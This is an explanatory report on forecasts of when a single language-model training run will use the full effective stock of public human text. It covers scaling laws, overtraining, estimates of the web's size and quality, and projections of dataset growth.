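# Forecasting when language-model training will use all public human text, and how overtraining changes the date

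## What is being forecast, and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train one by running an enormous amount of text, mostly human writing from the public web, through a network of adjustable numbers. They have used more text for each new model, but the public supply is finite. Forecasters have tried to estimate when a single training run will need as much text as that supply can usefully provide.

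The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI. It gives a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Those years assume that developers divide their computing power between model size and data in the way that yields the best model. Many developers instead train a smaller model on more text, which is called overtraining. This brings the date forward to 2027 if the largest models are moderately overtrained, and to 2025 in the most extreme case the group considered.

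### Tokens, parameters and computation

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. In English, a token averages about 0.8 of a word, or four bytes of plain text. Villalobos and colleagues count both the supply of text and the demand for it in tokens, and they checked how much the choice of tokenizer matters. The common tokenizers agree closely on ordinary web pages, at a little over four characters per token, but less closely on other kinds of text. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4 averages 4.4 characters per token on web text and 2.1 on modern Chinese poetry. A token count for the whole web is therefore approximate.

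Pretraining is the long first stage of training and uses nearly all the text. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. The training program then compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. The number of parameters, N, sets the model's size and how much computation it takes to run. The number of tokens in the training dataset is D.

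Computation comes in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Passing one token through a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. The total for a training run is therefore roughly

C = 6ND

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

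When training data is repeated, the symbol D could mean either the number of unique tokens or the total number of tokens seen in training. A full pass through the dataset is called an epoch, so four epochs over 10 trillion unique tokens amount to 40 trillion tokens seen. The formula for C uses the total seen. The forecast assumes a single epoch when estimating demand, which makes the two counts equal, and includes the value of repeated passes in its estimate of supply.

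### Why a fixed amount of computation has a best split

A developer usually knows in advance how many chips are available and for how long, so the compute budget C is given. The developer then chooses how to divide C between model size and training tokens, since a larger model can be trained on fewer tokens with the same compute.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict the outcome. They describe a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text. Some of that loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The rest, the reducible loss L, shrinks as the model or its dataset grows:

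L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A/Nᵃ is the penalty for having too few parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the penalty for having too little data. With C fixed, raising N lowers the first penalty but forces D down, which raises the second. A very small model uses computation on text it lacks the capacity to absorb, while a very large one stops training before it has processed enough text. The loss is lowest at a size between these extremes, where a·A/Nᵃ = b·B/Dᵇ and a one per cent change in N affects the loss as much as a one per cent change in D.

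Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, located that minimum by experiment. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they held computation at nine fixed levels and varied the model size. At each level, the final loss fell to a clear minimum and then rose as models got larger. As computation increased, the best N and D grew in nearly equal proportion, each roughly as the square root of C. Training at the best ratio, which stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter, is called compute-optimal. They then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, but scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a broad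 exam-style benchmark.

This result matters to the forecast because it implies that demand for text grows much faster than earlier work suggested. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that developers should put most extra computation into larger models, with data growing only as computation to the power 0.27. A hundredfold increase in computation would then require about 3.5 times as much text, compared with ten times as much under the Chinchilla rule.

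N and D grow equally when the exponents a and b are the same, because the balance condition then fixes D/N at a constant for any C. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives this for exponents of one third and finds that the Chinchilla runs fit. The constant's value, 20, is empirical, and estimates of it have differed. The third method of Hoffmann and colleagues, which fits the formula directly, gave constants that imply about 70 tokens per parameter. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the data from a published graph, traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that had stopped too early, and got about 20 from their own fit. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%, but that the ratio stays near 20 under every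 interpretation of them.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter may not suit today's models. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained about 1,300 models with tokenizers that cut text more finely or more coarsely. They found that the best ratio is steadier when measured in bytes per parameter than in tokens per parameter. It is about 60 bytes for English and 96 for Russian, whose script takes more bytes. With an ordinary English tokenizer, 60 bytes is roughly 13 tokens. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses the 20-to-1 rule as a yardstick but warns that the best ratio for its newer architecture and filtered data may differ. An error of this size changes the forecast only mildly, because the data requirement depends on the square root of the ratio. Replacing 20 with 13 cuts the requirement by about a fifth.

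### Overtraining and its cost in data

The overtraining factor, k, is a model's tokens per parameter divided by the compute-optimal ratio. A compute-optimal model has k = 1. If the optimal ratio is 20, a model trained on 100 tokens per parameter has k = 5. A model with k below 1 is undertrained, which saves data but requires a bigger model.

The effect on data follows in two steps. By definition D/N = 20k, so N = D/(20k). Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/(20k), and therefore

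D = √(20kC/6)

At a fixed amount of computation, the data requirement grows as the square root of k. Fivefold overtraining takes √5, or about 2.24, times as much data, and hundredfold overtraining takes ten times as much. The square root appears because the model shrinks as the dataset grows. A developer who keeps the model the same size and trains it for longer needs k times as much data and k times as much computation.

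Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column below uses the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted.

| Overtraining factor k | Tokens per parameter | Parameters N | Dataset D | Reducible loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 0.063 |
| 5 | 100 | 408 billion | 41 trillion | 0.066 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 91 billion | 183 trillion | 0.087 |

The first row agrees well with the original study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues projected 21.2 trillion tokens for a model of one trillion parameters at 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

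Loss changes little near the compute-optimal model size, so moderate overtraining does little harm to the model. At k = 5, a compute-optimal run would reach the same loss with about three quarters of the compute. The penalty is serious at k = 100, where a compute-optimal run would need only about a sixth of the compute. These estimates are extrapolated from models with at most 16 billion parameters, and the one for k = 100 is the least reliable.

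Developers accept the penalty because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the model in the bottom row needs a tenth as much compute per token as the one in the top row. This saving applies to every token generated, so a popular service saves more the longer people use it.

Developers now train models on far more tokens per parameter than they used to. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 at 1.7 tokens per parameter (k = 0.09) and Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, at 1,875 (k = 94). *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for 257 base models, which are models as they stand after pretraining. The median was 1,040 tokens seen per parameter for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters (k = 52) and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion (k of about 10). Both medians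 are for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, and their median was 1,640 tokens per active parameter. Converting that figure to k is unreliable because the 20-to-1 ratio comes from experiments on dense models.

PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* used "overtrain" in a different sense, to mean going over the same sources several times. That is repetition, and a developer can heavily overtrain a model without it, in a single pass over fresh text.

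### What full use means

The forecast date is the year of full use, also called exhaustion, when one training run uses a dataset as large as the effective stock. To estimate the effective stock, forecasters start with the raw stock, which is all public human-written text, measured in tokens. They remove text too poor to help a model, then multiply what remains to account for the value of repeated passes. Suppose that 100 trillion tokens survive the filter, and that several passes over them train a model as well as 300 trillion fresh tokens would. The effective stock is then 300 trillion tokens, and full use comes when a run uses that many, counting repeats. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

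Set against that central estimate, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 6% of the stock at k = 1 and 61% at k = 100. Turning the formula round gives the computation at which a run reaches full use of an effective stock of S tokens:

C = 6S²/(20k)

Because k is in the denominator, fivefold overtraining uses up the stock with a fifth of the computation. For a stock of 400 trillion tokens, about what Villalobos and colleagues project for 2028, the formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP at k = 1, in line with their published figure of 5 × 10²⁸. For k = 5 they give 6 × 10²⁷, a somewhat larger drop than the formula implies, partly because the stock is a little smaller in the earlier year. Fivefold overtraining requires 2.24 times as much text for the same computation, but this moves the date only roughly a year earlier because datasets have been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

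"Exhaustion" is a misleading synonym for full use, because later training runs, including competitors', can use the same tokens again. A great deal of text would also never have gone into any model, including everything the quality filter rejects and the private messages and closed platforms that the estimate excludes. People would also keep writing. A single run is enough to set the date, so most developers could still be using far smaller datasets at that point.

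Models could still improve after full use. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the forecast, told PBS that developers who hit the limit can't really scale up their models "efficiently anymore". They can no longer keep N and D growing together on public human text alone. They could still put extra computation into larger, undertrained models or turn to other kinds of data, and Villalobos and colleagues expect some approach of this kind to work.

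The date therefore depends on S, the growth of D and the k that developers choose. Researchers estimate the stock, S, from measurements of the web and search-engine indexes, and the growth in demand, D, from past dataset sizes and projections of computing power. They use economic models to estimate how much overtraining would be profitable, and experiments to test whether very long training still improves models and how much repeated tokens help. They can check all of this evidence against the models developers have released since 2024.

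## Measuring how much public human text exists

Nobody has a complete count of the text on the public web, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the raw stock in two ways. The forecast uses the first estimate, which starts from the number of pages in Google's index. The second adds up what internet users write and serves as an upper limit.

### Counting pages in Google's index

A search engine's index is the list of pages it can return as results. Villalobos and colleagues measured Google's because most people search with it, and they expect its size to be within a factor of two to five of the whole indexed web. They used a method that van den Bosch and colleagues published in 2016. For example, if a word appears in one of every 1,000 pages in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 250 million results for it, then Google's index holds 250 billion pages, assuming the word is equally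 common there. Villalobos and colleagues did this for 100 "pivot words", chosen at even logarithmic steps from common to rare. The word frequencies came from RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of English web pages.

The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 to 1,200 billion that reflects how much the estimates varied from word to word. Averaging over 100 words removes much of the random noise but not errors that affect every word. For instance, Villalobos and colleagues used Google's programming interface, which gave about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words, so using the search page would have halved their estimate. Because the words are English, the total also depends on how much of the web is in English. That share is about 45% in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but one survey reports 20%, which would make the total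 2.25 times as large. A 2024 article by Shepard, which Villalobos and colleagues list among their references, puts Google's index at 400 billion documents, well inside the interval.

The next step is to convert pages to tokens. The average page in Common Crawl held about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, so the estimate uses 7,000. At four bytes per token, that is 1,750 tokens a page, or about 440 trillion tokens for 250 billion pages. The published median is a little higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws each factor at random from a range and multiplies the draws. The range for bytes per token, 2 to 5, extends further below four than above it, which probably explains the difference. The 95% interval is 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens, and nearly all of its width comes from uncertainty in the page count.

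Common Crawl gives a firmer but smaller figure, since anyone can download it. By 2024 it had captured over 250 billion pages, but many were repeat captures, leaving only about 75 billion distinct addresses. At 1,750 tokens each, these contain the 130 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues report. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a collection of text extracted from every Common Crawl capture from 2013 to 2022. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put that collection at 240 trillion tokens. The two counts are compatible because the collection keeps repeat captures.

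### Adding up what people write

The second estimate is based on the number of internet users instead of the number of web pages. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied United Nations population figures by the share of people online, which they modelled as an S-shaped curve passing 50% in 2016. The result closely matches the historical number of internet users. They used user statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They then assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, scaled the 2024 figure to the number of users in each earlier year, and added the yearly amounts. This gives 3,100 trillion tokens, roughly ten years of output at the 2024 rate.

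| Stock | Median, trillion tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Much of the text in the bottom row is private. The same authors estimate that messages on Meta's apps alone come to about 165 trillion tokens a year, close to their low figure for all uploads. The sum also assumes that nobody deletes anything. It is therefore an upper limit on the public stock and gives little indication of how far below that limit the stock lies. Its interval, less than a factor of three wide, looks too narrow. Villalobos and colleagues warn that their estimate of the text on closed platforms, which uses the same kind of statistics, is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

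### How fast the stock grows

In the forecast, the stock of public human text grows by 0 to 10% a year. The range is wide because the evidence conflicts. People keep publishing new web pages, but the size of Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average for about a decade. Over a similar period, the number of internet users rose by about 2% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%.

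Villalobos and colleagues offer three explanations for the flat index. Pages may be disappearing about as fast as people create them. Most studies of broken links find that 2% to 16% of links stop working each year. Google may also be keeping its index at a fixed size to control costs, dropping the least useful pages as better ones appear. Or both Google and Common Crawl may favour English-speaking and Western countries, and so miss the places where most new internet users live.

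These explanations have different consequences for the supply of text. If pages are vanishing, a developer who keeps old crawls has more text than remains online. If Google is capping its index, the web itself is growing, but mostly in pages a quality filter might reject. A Western bias would mean the stock is larger than 510 trillion tokens and much of the growth is in other languages.

The text on an average page has lengthened by 2 to 4% a year, so the total would grow somewhat even if the number of pages stayed constant. At the upper end, a balance between new pages and broken links suggests a creation rate of around 10% a year. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that growth could be much faster, because the average user would have to write more each year, and measures such as tweets per user have stayed roughly constant. In their count of internet users, a year's output is about a tenth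 of the accumulated total, which implies a rate near the top of the range.

The assumed growth rate of the stock has a limited effect on the forecast. If the stock grew by 20% a year instead of 10%, it would be about 2.4 times as large after ten years, and training datasets grow by that factor in one year.

### From the raw stock to the effective stock

Text quality has no standard measure, so Villalobos and colleagues consider one dataset higher quality than another of similar size if it produces a better model. They are 95% confident that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance.

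Villalobos and colleagues then account for training on the same text more than once. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues implied that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size in fresh text. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make. Their online summary gives the gain as a factor of 2 to 5. The calculation below uses a raw stock of 500 trillion tokens.

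| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stock, trillion tokens | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Share that passes the quality filter | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Usable unique text, trillion tokens | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Multiplier for repeated passes | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Effective stock, trillion tokens | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |

The bottom row matches the published central estimate and its 90% interval. However, the table holds the raw stock fixed, even though it is the least certain input. If the raw stock, the quality share and the multiplier vary independently over their stated ranges, the 90% interval is roughly 80 to 1,250 trillion. The published interval is therefore slightly narrow but reasonable.

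Their figure for 2028 is higher, about 400 trillion, because the amount of text grows. At 5% a year, 300 trillion in 2024 would become about 365 trillion by 2028, and both published figures are heavily rounded.

The group's estimates have depended heavily on what they counted as high-quality text. In 2022, they assumed that good training data had to be about half web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Because curated text is scarce, they put the high-quality stock at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up by 2024. After later experiments, they concluded that carefully filtered web text was enough, which raised their estimate about fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once multiplied it again by 2 to 5.

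### Checking the quality share against its sources

The 10% to 40% range is based mainly on two 2023 studies, and Villalobos and colleagues seem to have misread a number in each.

In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) started from Common Crawl and kept only English pages, which left 48% of the documents. They then removed spam, repetitive pages and stray lines such as navigation buttons, leaving 23%. Removing duplicates left about a tenth of the original, or five trillion tokens. To test each stage, they trained one-billion-parameter models on 27 billion tokens and averaged their scores on a set of benchmark tasks. The average was 52.7% with unfiltered English text, 54.3% after filtering and 56.2% after also removing duplicates. Training on The Pile, a well-known curated collection, gave 53.4%.

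This supports the idea that filtered web text can replace curated text. Villalobos and colleagues write that the filtering reduced the dataset by around 30%, but Penedo and colleagues report 50.8% in their own table, which means about half the English text remained.

In the second study, *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to improve on text that had already passed such filters. They ranked passages by perplexity, a measure of how poorly an existing language model predicts the text, and trained new models on the top, middle or bottom of the ranking. Keeping only the middle half lowered the new models' perplexity on unseen text by 0.97% compared with using everything, and keeping the middle 30% did almost as well.

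Marion and colleagues worked with a random sample of about a fifth of the snapshot, because training so many models on all of it would have taken too much compute. They found that half of the filtered text was enough. Villalobos and colleagues misread this to mean that the best result used 10% of the original crawl, because they thought ordinary filters had left 20% and pruning had halved it. Marion and colleagues' models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the gains were about 1%. A much larger model might still learn something from the discarded half.

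The two errors largely cancel. If half the text passes the ordinary filters and half of that survives pruning, the share kept is 25%, near the middle of the range that Villalobos and colleagues chose. The assumption that half passes the ordinary filters is close to what Mohri and colleagues measured in a sample of Common Crawl. An English filter kept 28.2% of the tokens and the full set of RefinedWeb-style filters kept 13%, so about 46% of the English text passed.

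Duplicates could lower the usable share. Filtering and deduplication together cut Penedo and colleagues' English text by 75.4%, so duplicates made up about half of the text that passed the filters. Some were captures of the same address in different months, which a count of index pages leaves out. Others were licences, boilerplate and articles copied across sites. The index may include many of these, and Villalobos and colleagues don't deduct them separately. Even removing the full half would leave a usable share of about 12%, which is still within the range.

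Most developers of open datasets keep much less. *Dolma* (2024) reports that language filtering and a first round of duplicate removal cut its crawl data by 84%. *Olmo 3* (2025) started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents, of which 38.7 billion (15%) passed its basic and English filters. Further processing shrank the result again. *SwaFlow* (2026) counts 6.35 trillion tokens in Dolma 3 Mix, a training corpus of the same family, including 4.79 trillion from Common Crawl. DCLM-Baseline, another widely used dataset, holds 3.8 trillion tokens. Its filters kept 2.1% of all tokens in Mohri and colleagues' sample, or about 7% of the English ones.

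The sizes of these corpora show how much text developers wanted at a given budget. A developer whose budget covers training on only a few trillion tokens has good reason to choose the best few trillion, and can leave out other usable text.

### Whether larger training runs need less filtering

If more computation makes weaker text worth using, the usable share at full use will be higher than current datasets suggest. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents evidence that it does. Its experiments ranked documents by how well they matched a set of benchmark tasks, then varied the share kept for training. On a pool of text that had already passed RefinedWeb-style filters, the best share rose from the top 3% towards the top 10% as computation (C) grew. In the fitted formula, the best share is proportional to C^0.14 and reaches 10% at 10²³ FLOP. On another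 pool, the exponent was 0.25 and the predicted share was 30%. At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where Villalobos and colleagues place full use, the formulas predict that the best share would be about 60% of the first pool and all of the second.

That is a very long extrapolation, and a similar experiment does not support it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested a classifier that scores documents by their resemblance to a high-quality sample. The best cut-off showed no clear trend across model sizes and training lengths once noise in the results was taken into account. The paper suggests that extrapolation may have produced the trend in the earlier work.

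Mohri and colleagues asked whether a large enough budget makes all filtering unnecessary. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on each for many passes. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the raw sample than on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the raw sample than with any filtered version. Larger models even improved when the researchers added documents with their words shuffled into random order.

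The amount of training needed grew quickly with the size of the sample. For a model of one billion parameters, raw text beat the RefinedWeb version after about one pass with 670 million tokens, three with two billion and ten with ten billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate across more than four orders of magnitude in dataset size to project that the full 240 trillion tokens would need about 10³⁰ FLOP, 20 times the computation at the forecast's point of full use. Filtering should therefore still help when the stock is forecast to run out. If the projection is right, though, the effective stock keeps growing with computation beyond that point, and could eventually be about five times the central estimate.

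### What crawlers can still reach

The raw stock includes text that developers may be unable to collect. Common Crawl follows robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may not fetch, and deletes pages on request. *DataComp-LM* notes that those limits also apply to the 240-trillion-token pool. Common Crawl now publishes a registry of the legal opt-out requests it has received from publishers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media.

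Most of this loss does not show up in Google's index. A site owner can block crawlers that collect training data and still let Google list the site, so the page count stays the same. Blocking therefore reduces the amount of text that a law-abiding developer can use, but the 510 trillion figure does not change. The reduction mainly affects new pages, because older captures stay in Common Crawl's archive unless Common Crawl removes them.

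Recent crawls are smaller, but their sizes do not show how much of the decline is due to blocking. The November 2026 crawl has 2.2 billion pages, compared with 2.61 billion in October 2025. Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists 45.2 million hosts (roughly, separate sites) and 636 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 40.8 million hosts and 479 million new addresses. However, each crawl is only a sample, and Common Crawl attributes changes in size to its supply of starting addresses, its schedule for revisiting pages and technical problems, any of which could explain the drop of about a tenth in hosts.

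The counts of new addresses are more useful as a rough check on growth. Twelve crawls like these would add about 6 to 8 billion addresses a year, or 8 to 10% of the 75 billion in the archive in 2024. At 1,750 tokens each, they would add 10 to 13 trillion raw tokens a year. The web could be growing more slowly than this, since some of these pages are old ones that the crawler has only just found, and others have since disappeared. This evidence doesn't suggest growth far above the forecast's 10% ceiling.

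### Web pages written by AI

A growing part of the web is not human text. The best recent measurement is from the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran about 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026 through Open Pangram, a program that looks for statistical traces of AI writing. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them.

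That sample mixes old pages with new ones. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% showed signs of AI authorship, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. The increase is mostly on commercial sites. On .com addresses, the share rose from 1.1% in the second half of 2022 to 3.8% in early 2024 and 9.4% in early 2026. It was still about 1% on .edu and .gov addresses.

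The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which suggests roughly how often it mistakes human writing for AI writing. An error that small hardly affects a reading of 35%. A larger problem is that the count includes human articles heavily edited with AI, which may still contain new human information. It also measures pages rather than tokens, and only pages in English.

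AI text has only a small effect on the estimate of the existing stock. Removing 10% of the pages would reduce 510 trillion tokens to about 460 trillion, a minor change compared with the interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The forecast's starting figure is affected even less, because the web contained much less AI text in early 2024. The effect on growth is larger. If AI generates 35% of new pages, a web that adds 10% a year gains only about 6.5% in human text, and the human share of new pages may keep falling. AI text could also be more common in training datasets than on the web as a whole, because fluent prose may pass quality filters that reject clumsy human pages. Mohri and colleagues consider it unclear whether AI text harms a model.

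### Text in Chinese and other languages

The 510 trillion tokens cover all languages, and developers cannot freely substitute text in one language for text in another. In China, the supply of Chinese text has become a concern. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. WeChat and Douyin, two of the country's largest platforms, do not share their data with outside developers, and Chinese publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their work. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028.

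W3Techs, a company that surveys websites, puts Chinese at 1.3% of sites, which probably understates how much Chinese text exists. A site with ten pages counts as much as one with ten million. On the same basis, W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% in August 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, instead estimates shares of web pages, with English at 20%, Chinese at 19% and Spanish at 7.7%. Its figure for Chinese drops to 2.8% on the million most visited sites, so the choice of sites explains much of the disagreement.

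If OBDILCI is right that English makes up 20% of the web rather than 45%, the raw stock is larger than the forecast assumes. The estimate from pivot words would be 2.25 times as large, or about 1,150 trillion tokens. Most of the extra text would be in languages that Common Crawl covers poorly, including Chinese, and some would be on sites that outside crawlers cannot access. A developer with its own crawler or platform could gain a lot from this text, while one that relies on Common Crawl would gain very little.

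Text in smaller languages is scarce by any count. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset filtered from the web, has 9.1 billion words of Lithuanian, 8.3 billion of Catalan and 6.6 billion of Estonian. RefinedWeb's English text is several hundred times larger than any of these. A model can already train on all the available text in such a language many times over, years before any run uses all of the total stock of public human text.

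## Projecting how fast training datasets grow

The effective stock grows by at most about a tenth each year, so the forecast date depends heavily on how fast developers enlarge their datasets. In early 2024 the largest known training datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, between a thirtieth and a twentieth of the estimated stock. Villalobos and colleagues projected dataset sizes in two ways. The historical projection extends the past trend. The compute-based projection estimates how much text the largest training run would use, based on a forecast of its compute. The published dates come from an equal mixture of the two projections.

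### Extending the past trend

For the historical projection, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a growth rate to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models released between 2010 and 2024. They estimated that datasets grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. One OOM is a factor of ten, so datasets became about 2.4 times as large each year. The 95% interval is 0.27 to 0.48 OOM, or 1.9 to 3.0 times a year. After four years, datasets would be 12 times as large at the low end and 83 times as large at the high end.

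Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. The forecast stock for 2028 is 400 trillion tokens, which is 26.7 times as large, or 1.43 OOM. At 0.38 OOM per year, datasets would grow that much in 3.8 years and reach the stock in early 2028. Starting from 10 trillion tokens instead would add about half a year.

Some of the causes of past dataset growth may not last, and a fitted trend does not identify them. Training Llama 3 70B took about 20 times as much computation as training GPT-3 and 50 times as much text. With a constant number of tokens per parameter, 20 times the computation would have required only √20, or about 4.5, times the text. The remaining factor of 11 came from the rise in tokens per parameter, from 1.7 to 214. About half of that rise, on a logarithmic scale, was a correction from GPT-3's very low ratio to the compute-optimal 20, which developers can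 make only once. The other half was overtraining. This comparison is crude because it uses only two models, but it shows that extending the trend means assuming either that developers will keep raising tokens per parameter or that computation will grow fast enough to make up the difference.

### Deriving dataset size from computation

In the 2022 version of their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues described the historical method as naive because it ignores the supply of computing power. They therefore added the compute-based projection, which takes a forecast of C, the computation in the largest training run of each year, and assumes that the developer splits it in the compute-optimal way:

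D = √(20C/6)

By this formula, a model trained on the 400 trillion tokens expected for 2028 would have about 20 trillion parameters and take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train.

Because of the square root, datasets grow half as fast as computation in orders of magnitude. The exact exponent depends on the scaling law. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) lists five pairs of fitted exponents from three studies. Under those fits, the best dataset size grows as computation raised to a power between 0.44 and 0.55, so one half is a reasonable round figure.

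The forecast of C goes back to a 2022 study by Epoch AI, *Projecting compute trends in machine learning*. Since about 2010, the computation used to train leading models had doubled every six months. Before then it had doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with Moore's law, the long-run rate of improvement in computer chips. The faster rate cannot last indefinitely because it requires developers' spending to keep growing faster than the economy.

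Epoch AI gave a 75% weight to the six-month doubling continuing for about eight years after 2022, 20% to about twelve years and 5% to about eighteen. Most of the weight falls on a change around 2030, so the compute-based projection slows at about that time. The slowdown is gradual because the simulations blend the two growth rates and shift towards the slower one. The researchers chose the weights as best guesses and described the results as projections of past trends, not predictions.

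In the median simulation, the largest training run grows from 10^25.90 FLOP in 2025 to 10^28.67 in 2030 and 10^32.42 in 2040. That is 0.55 orders of magnitude a year until 2030 and 0.38 a year afterwards. Compute-optimal datasets would grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year until 2030 and 1.5 a year afterwards.

The table below compares the two projections. The historical column starts from 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The compute-based column applies the formula to the 2022 medians, with the value for 2028 interpolated.

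| Year | Historical projection, trillion tokens | Largest run, FLOP | Compute-based projection, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 36 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 16 |
| 2028 | 500 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 110 |
| 2030 | 2,900 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 395 |

### The mixture and its interval

On these figures, datasets reach 400 trillion tokens by early 2028 if the historical trend continues, and in about 2030 if computation follows the 2022 medians. Neither projection is clearly better. The historical one reflects what developers have done, including their move towards more text per parameter, but it doesn't account for limits on computing power. The compute-based one does, but it relies on a forecast of computation and on developers following the Chinchilla rule, which many don't.

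Villalobos and colleagues combined the two projections in an equally weighted mixture, so half of the simulated futures come from each. Unlike averaging the two dataset sizes for each year, this keeps both the fast futures and the slow ones.

The resulting median is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. In their online summary, Villalobos and colleagues also expect a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, but the median projection in the 2022 compute study doesn't reach that size until 2030. The most likely explanation is that they converted the mixture's 2028 dataset size into compute, in which case the FLOP figure is not separate evidence for the date.

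The interval gives the years in which the largest training dataset should first match the effective stock, with 80% probability. It accounts for uncertainty about the size of the stock, the historical growth rate and the future supply of computation, but assumes that current trends continue. The compute-based half of the projection assumes no overtraining, and the group calculated the earlier dates under overtraining separately. The interval does not account for the chance that developers switch to other kinds of data before they reach the limit.

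The interval extends two years before the median and four years after it, probably because of the compute-based projection. If the stock and the growth rate vary independently over their published ranges, the historical projection alone gives an 80% interval of roughly late 2026 to mid-2029. The 2022 compute study allows much slower growth. At the low end of its range, a compute-optimal run in 2030 would use only 41 trillion tokens, and datasets would not reach 400 trillion until the late 2030s. Most of the probability after 2030 therefore depends on computation growing more slowly than it has so far.

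### The 2022 forecast and what changed

The group's first forecast was much more pessimistic, but later accounts of it give different dates. In their November 2022 summary, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that developers would exhaust high-quality language data "before 2026". In its 2024 summary, the same group wrote that the earlier paper had predicted 2024.

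The dates 2024 and "before 2026" both come from the same table in the first version of *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos and colleagues. The historical projection had a median of mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. The compute-based projection had a median of early 2024 and an interval ending in early 2025. So 2024 was the central estimate, and "before 2026" was a cautious statement of the upper end. Elsewhere the same version gives a range of 2023 to 2027. The 2024 revision kept the main title, so the two forecasts are easy to confuse.

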